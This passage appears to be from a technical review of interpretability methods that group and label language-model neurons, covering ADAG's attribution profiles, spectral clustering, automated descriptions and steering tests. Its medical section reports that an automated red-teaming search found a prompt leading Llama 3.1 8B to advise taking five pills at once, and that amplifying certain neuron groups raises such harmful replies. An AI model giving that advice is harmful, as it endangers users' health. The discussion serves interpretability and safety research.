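To work out what a neuron does, researchers usually look at the texts on which it activates most strongly and at the tokens its output vector directly promotes. Both kinds of evidence concentrate on the token where the neuron is active. ADAG instead uses an attribution profile, which consists of two vectors for each prompt. If $e_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the logit of candidate token $j$, the entries for neuron $k$ are

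$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial e_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j = h_k\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_k}.$$

The first vector divides the neuron's activation among the input tokens. The second gives the neuron's contribution to each of the top five logits. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, of which 2.6 comes from "Dallas" and 0.4 from "state". If it adds 1.5 to the "Austin" logit, 1.2 to the "Texas" logit and nothing to the "The" logit, we can tell that it responds to Dallas and promotes answers related to Texas.

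Arora and colleagues tested whether a neuron's immediate context would have been enough to explain its activation. They picked 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and searched 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, for each neuron's 20 most positive and 20 most negative activations. They then measured how much of the input attribution fell on nearby tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers.

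The effects of early neurons are also spread out across positions. On 100 of the documents, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the logit of the actual next token was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time. This is consistent with the agreement circuits, where neurons at "secretaries" influence a verb several words later.

ADAG's profiles also leave out the start-of-text marker, which receives most of the input attribution in later layers, probably because attention heads often put their weight there when there is nothing useful to retrieve. The profile of a late neuron may therefore cover less than half of its activation. The experiment also measured only where attribution falls, so it did not show whether descriptions based on nearby text are wrong. To test that, researchers would have to describe the same neurons from both kinds of evidence and compare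 the results.

### From profiles to groups

ADAG compares two neurons by the cosine similarity of their profiles, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It computes one similarity for the inputs, $a$, and one for the outputs, $c$, then sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2\,a^{+}c^{+}}{a^{+}+c^{+}}, \qquad a^{+} = \max(0, a), \quad c^{+} = \max(0, c).$$

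With an input similarity of 0.8 and an output similarity of 0.2, the result is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.32. An ordinary mean would be more lenient:

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | ADAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.30 | 0 |

The last row is the reason for the rule. Two neurons may both respond to "Dallas" while one raises the logit for "Austin" and the other lowers it. If they were grouped together, the effects of ablating them would partly cancel.

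ADAG then averages the similarity over the prompts where both neurons remain after pruning. If there are no such prompts, their similarity is zero. In the capitals task, a neuron for Texas and a neuron for California may never appear in the same circuit, in which case their similarity would be zero even if each played the same role for its own state. Pruning may therefore be one reason ADAG finds so many groups for particular states.

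The next step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network. If $S$ is the matrix of similarities and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the algorithm computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

and takes the eigenvectors with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron $k$ coordinates, and strongly linked neurons get similar ones. For example, suppose that neurons 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, neurons 3 and 4 also have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has 0.1. For $k = 2$, the eigenvectors are proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which put neurons 1 and 2 at one point and neurons 3 and 4 at another. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the points into $k$ groups.

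Arora and colleagues compared this procedure with alternatives on the capitals task. With 64 groups, the results include:

| Method | Variation in group size | Silhouette score | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
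| k-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

The first measure is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean, so a high value means that a few groups contain most of the neurons. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when neurons are more similar to their own group than to the nearest other group. The last column gives the share of neuron pairs within a group whose contributions to the logits all have opposite signs.

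Normalising by $D$ accounts for most of the improvement in balance and in keeping opposing neurons apart. The harmonic mean makes a smaller difference. A silhouette score of 0.19 is low, so the groups overlap considerably, and many neurons could reasonably belong to more than one.

Researchers also have to choose the number of groups, $k$, by hand. Arora and colleagues used 64 for the capitals, 20 for a case about medical advice and 256 for addition. Using too few groups puts neurons with different roles together, while using too many splits one role across several groups. Ablating one of those groups may then have little effect because the others still perform the role. A role may have been split this way in the capitals task, where at least four groups have nearly the same description (suppressing direct answers to geography questions). Repeating the clustering with several values of $k$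 would show which groups depend on the choice.

### Writing and scoring descriptions

ADAG averages the profiles of the neurons in a group and describes the inputs and outputs separately:

1. A language model receives the prompts with the most important input tokens highlighted and writes a description of what activates the group.
2. A second model receives the description and the prompts without highlights, and predicts a score for each token.
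3. The program computes the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.
4. It repeats this for several candidate descriptions and keeps the one with the highest correlation.

The models describe the group's outputs using the candidate next tokens and the group's contribution to each, scaled from −10 to 10. Another model condenses the two descriptions into a label of a few words, such as "Dallas Texas" or "not[southern capitals]", where "not" means the group suppresses what is in the brackets.

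To compare these descriptions with human ones, Arora and colleagues used eight of their hand-made groups for the Dallas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same evidence, and the same model scored both sets:

| Group | Inputs, model | Inputs, human | Outputs, model | Outputs, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
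| Say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The model's input descriptions were about as good as the expert's, and its output descriptions scored higher than the expert's for seven of the eight groups and tied for the other. But each of the model's results is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score used in the comparison. Arora and colleagues found that increasing the attempts from 5 to 20 substantially raised the scores for input descriptions, so some of the model's advantage may come from more attempts.

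A description can also be wrong about whether a group promotes or suppresses a token, even when the correlation is high. Suppose a group's actual contributions to four tokens are 10, 4, 0 and −6, and the predictions are 9, 6, 4 and 1. Each prediction is half the actual value plus 4, so the correlation is a perfect 1. But the prediction for the last token is slightly positive, although the group strongly suppresses that token.

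The labels are less stable than one might expect from the scores. Group C36 has the label "Los Angeles California" in one part of the paper and "state tokens" in another. C39 appears as both "small state names" and "Delaware Wyoming". Readers could get very different ideas of what a group does depending on which label they saw.

### Grouping by description instead

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, described units before grouping them. A language model wrote each description from the texts that activated the unit most strongly, and a model then formed groups from the descriptions. They mainly used transcoder features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country. It cost about five cents per graph.

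Patel and colleagues also tried the method on MLP neurons, using ADAG's code to trace the circuits. The model placed only 21.6 per cent of the neurons in groups, compared with 60.2 per cent of the transcoder features. They suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept. The comparison is slightly uneven, because they kept about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 features, and lower-ranked units may be harder to place. The model grouped 32.1 neurons and 26.8 features per graph. The descriptions were also based on strongly activating texts, and these may be misleading for neurons that depend on distant words. Running the same method on attribution profiles would help to separate these explanations.

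Patel and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is the clearest evidence that a description can score well without explaining much. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues traced about 200 addition problems, and a language model judged that only 12 of the 1,885 resulting groups had names referring to this kind of mechanism. Most named a digit or symbol in the question. Yet a model correctly picked out which of ten features belonged to a group 87 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. "Digit 4" may accurately describe what a group responds to without explaining how the model uses it to add.

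*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) makes a related criticism of ADAG. ADAG groups neurons by attribution rather than by written descriptions, but language models still write and score its labels, and earlier work found that such descriptions can fail when researchers intervene on the units. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* instead runs the model on short prompts about chosen concepts and groups features by how they respond. This avoids written descriptions but requires researchers to guess the relevant concepts beforehand.

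### Changing the groups in the capitals and addition tasks

Steering is a better test of a description because the results can contradict it. On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues set each group's activations to zero in turn. Zeroing the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4 per cent. The model still identified the state but no longer gave its capital. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Both results are consistent with the labels.

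On other questions, the importance of the group for the individual state varied. With "Los Angeles California" removed, the probability of "Sacramento" was still 89.1 per cent. Removing "Georgia Savannah" reduced the probability of "Atlanta" to 5.5 per cent, compared with about 34 per cent in many of the other runs, and raised that of "Columbia", the capital of neighbouring South Carolina, to 4.9 per cent.

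The suppressing groups are harder to interpret. Eleven groups in the Dallas circuit have labels that begin with "not", so removing them should presumably make the answer more likely. But only one removal, that of "not[southern capitals]", raised the probability of "Austin" by more than half a percentage point. Several of these groups are described as suppressing both capitals and state names. Changing every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so these descriptions could be accurate even though the groups hardly affect the model's choice.

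Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 32B, a model about four times as large, and considered its circuit cleaner. Two groups of neurons were decisive on the Dallas question. Removing the one labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 to 2.6 per cent, and removing the one labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced it to 1.0 per cent. The second label is too narrow, since the model also needs that group to answer "Austin", and they describe it as a broad group for capitals.

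For addition, they traced 10,000 problems in about six hours on four GPUs and examined 18 + 24 in detail. Some groups of neurons had recognisable patterns. One was active when the sum was near 40 or 140, and another when it was even. This fits earlier findings that the model adds by combining many rough rules. Removing the even-sum group raised the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 to 2.8 and 1.5 per cent, while both were close to zero in most other runs. But 42 remained the top answer, with a probability above 70 per cent, whichever single group's activations they set to zero or doubled. If many rules support the same answer, researchers would have to remove several groups together to find out which combinations the answer depends on.

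### A case of harmful medical advice

The medical case began with an automated search for prompts that make Llama 3.1 8B behave badly. In the prompt it found, a user in a hurry complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice, mentions five pills left over from breakfast and can't remember which to take next. In one reply, the model recommended taking all five at once. Among the variants the earlier researchers tested, the rate of harmful advice ranged from 0 to 88.5 per cent.

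Arora and colleagues traced every variant from the last token before the reply and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. For each steering setting, they generated 50 replies and had a language model judge them. Effects matched correlations most clearly for two small groups, C3 and C9. C3 has 13 neurons and is active on the word "pills", and C9 has 23 and is active on "ridiculous". Doubling C9 made harmful advice much more common, which suggests that the user's complaint helps produce it. Researchers could check this by changing the word "ridiculous".

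Several labels don't match what the groups do. Without steering, 28 per cent of replies were harmful:

| Group | Label | Harmful replies at zero | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| C17 | Cautious medication hedging | 54% | 26% |
| C8 | Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| C10 | Safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |
| C1 | Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

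The labels for C3 and C17 are reasonable, because removing either group made harmful replies more common. C8's label also sounds protective, but removing C8 eliminated the harmful replies. C10 is labeled as a trigger for refusals, but doubling it more than doubled the harmful replies. Six of the 20 labels include the word "safety", but for five of those six, doubling the group raised the rate of harmful replies.

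Correlations did little better across all 20 groups, with the sign correctly predicting the effect of removal for only eight. C5 had the strongest correlation, at +0.74, which suggests that it promotes harmful advice, but removing it raised harmful replies to 46 per cent.

Some of these differences are probably noise. With 50 replies, a rate of 28 per cent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a change of 10 points could easily be chance. Doubling a group's activations also raised the rate for 17 of the 20 groups, including several that should have lowered it, so any large disturbance may weaken the model's caution on this prompt. Steering random groups of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to the neurons chosen.

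Steering also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5 per cent to 21 per cent without C3 and to 13 per cent with C9 doubled, although most replies were still readable. The absolute rates also depend on the judge. The earlier researchers reported harmful advice in 5.5 per cent of replies to the original prompt, while Arora and colleagues, using a different judge, found 28 per cent before any steering.

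### Searching for sufficient units

ADAG explains the roles of all the neurons in a set of circuits. In March 2026, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, had proposed looking only for a few units that are enough to produce an output. A rule $r$ in their method is a set of units, each held at a fixed activation. If $f(x)$ is the model's next token on prompt $x$, the rule's precision is

$$\mathrm{Prec}(r, x) = P\big[f(x' \mid r) = f(x)\big],$$

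where $x'$ is a randomly edited version of the prompt. If the model gives the original token on 46 of 50 edited prompts while the rule is in force, the precision is 92 per cent. Yu and colleagues call a rule sufficient if its precision is at least 90 per cent.

The search ranks units by their average contribution to the output and adds them one at a time, keeping each one only if it improves precision. Once the rule is sufficient, the search tries removing each unit and drops those the rule doesn't need. On film-review sentiment, the final rules had an average of 1.5 units and a precision of 91.9 per cent. On factual completions, they averaged 2.8 units and 92.6 per cent. Fixing the three to ten units with the highest attribution gave a precision of between 31 and 50 per cent, even after tuning how strongly to amplify them. The comparison favours the search because it selects units by precision,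 the same measure used to compare the methods.

These units are learned features, although Yu and colleagues call them neurons. They come from Circuit Tracer, a tool based on the method of Ameisen and colleagues, which replaces the MLP blocks with such features. We therefore can't tell from the results whether one or two MLP neurons could have the same effect.

Sufficiency also means something different in WASD than in a faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside the circuit. WASD leaves everything else running and holds its chosen units at 6.5 times the highest activation recorded on the edited prompts. A unit held that high could force an answer that the model normally reaches in another way.

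This matters less when the aim is to control the model's output. Yu and colleagues used four Chinese prompts to find units that would keep the output in Chinese, then fixed those units while the model completed English sentences. The model answered in Chinese 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent with prompting and 14.8 per cent when they fixed the units with the highest attribution. The same search could start from RelP scores for MLP neurons. Running it with activations kept within their normal range would show how many neurons are enough without extreme amplification.
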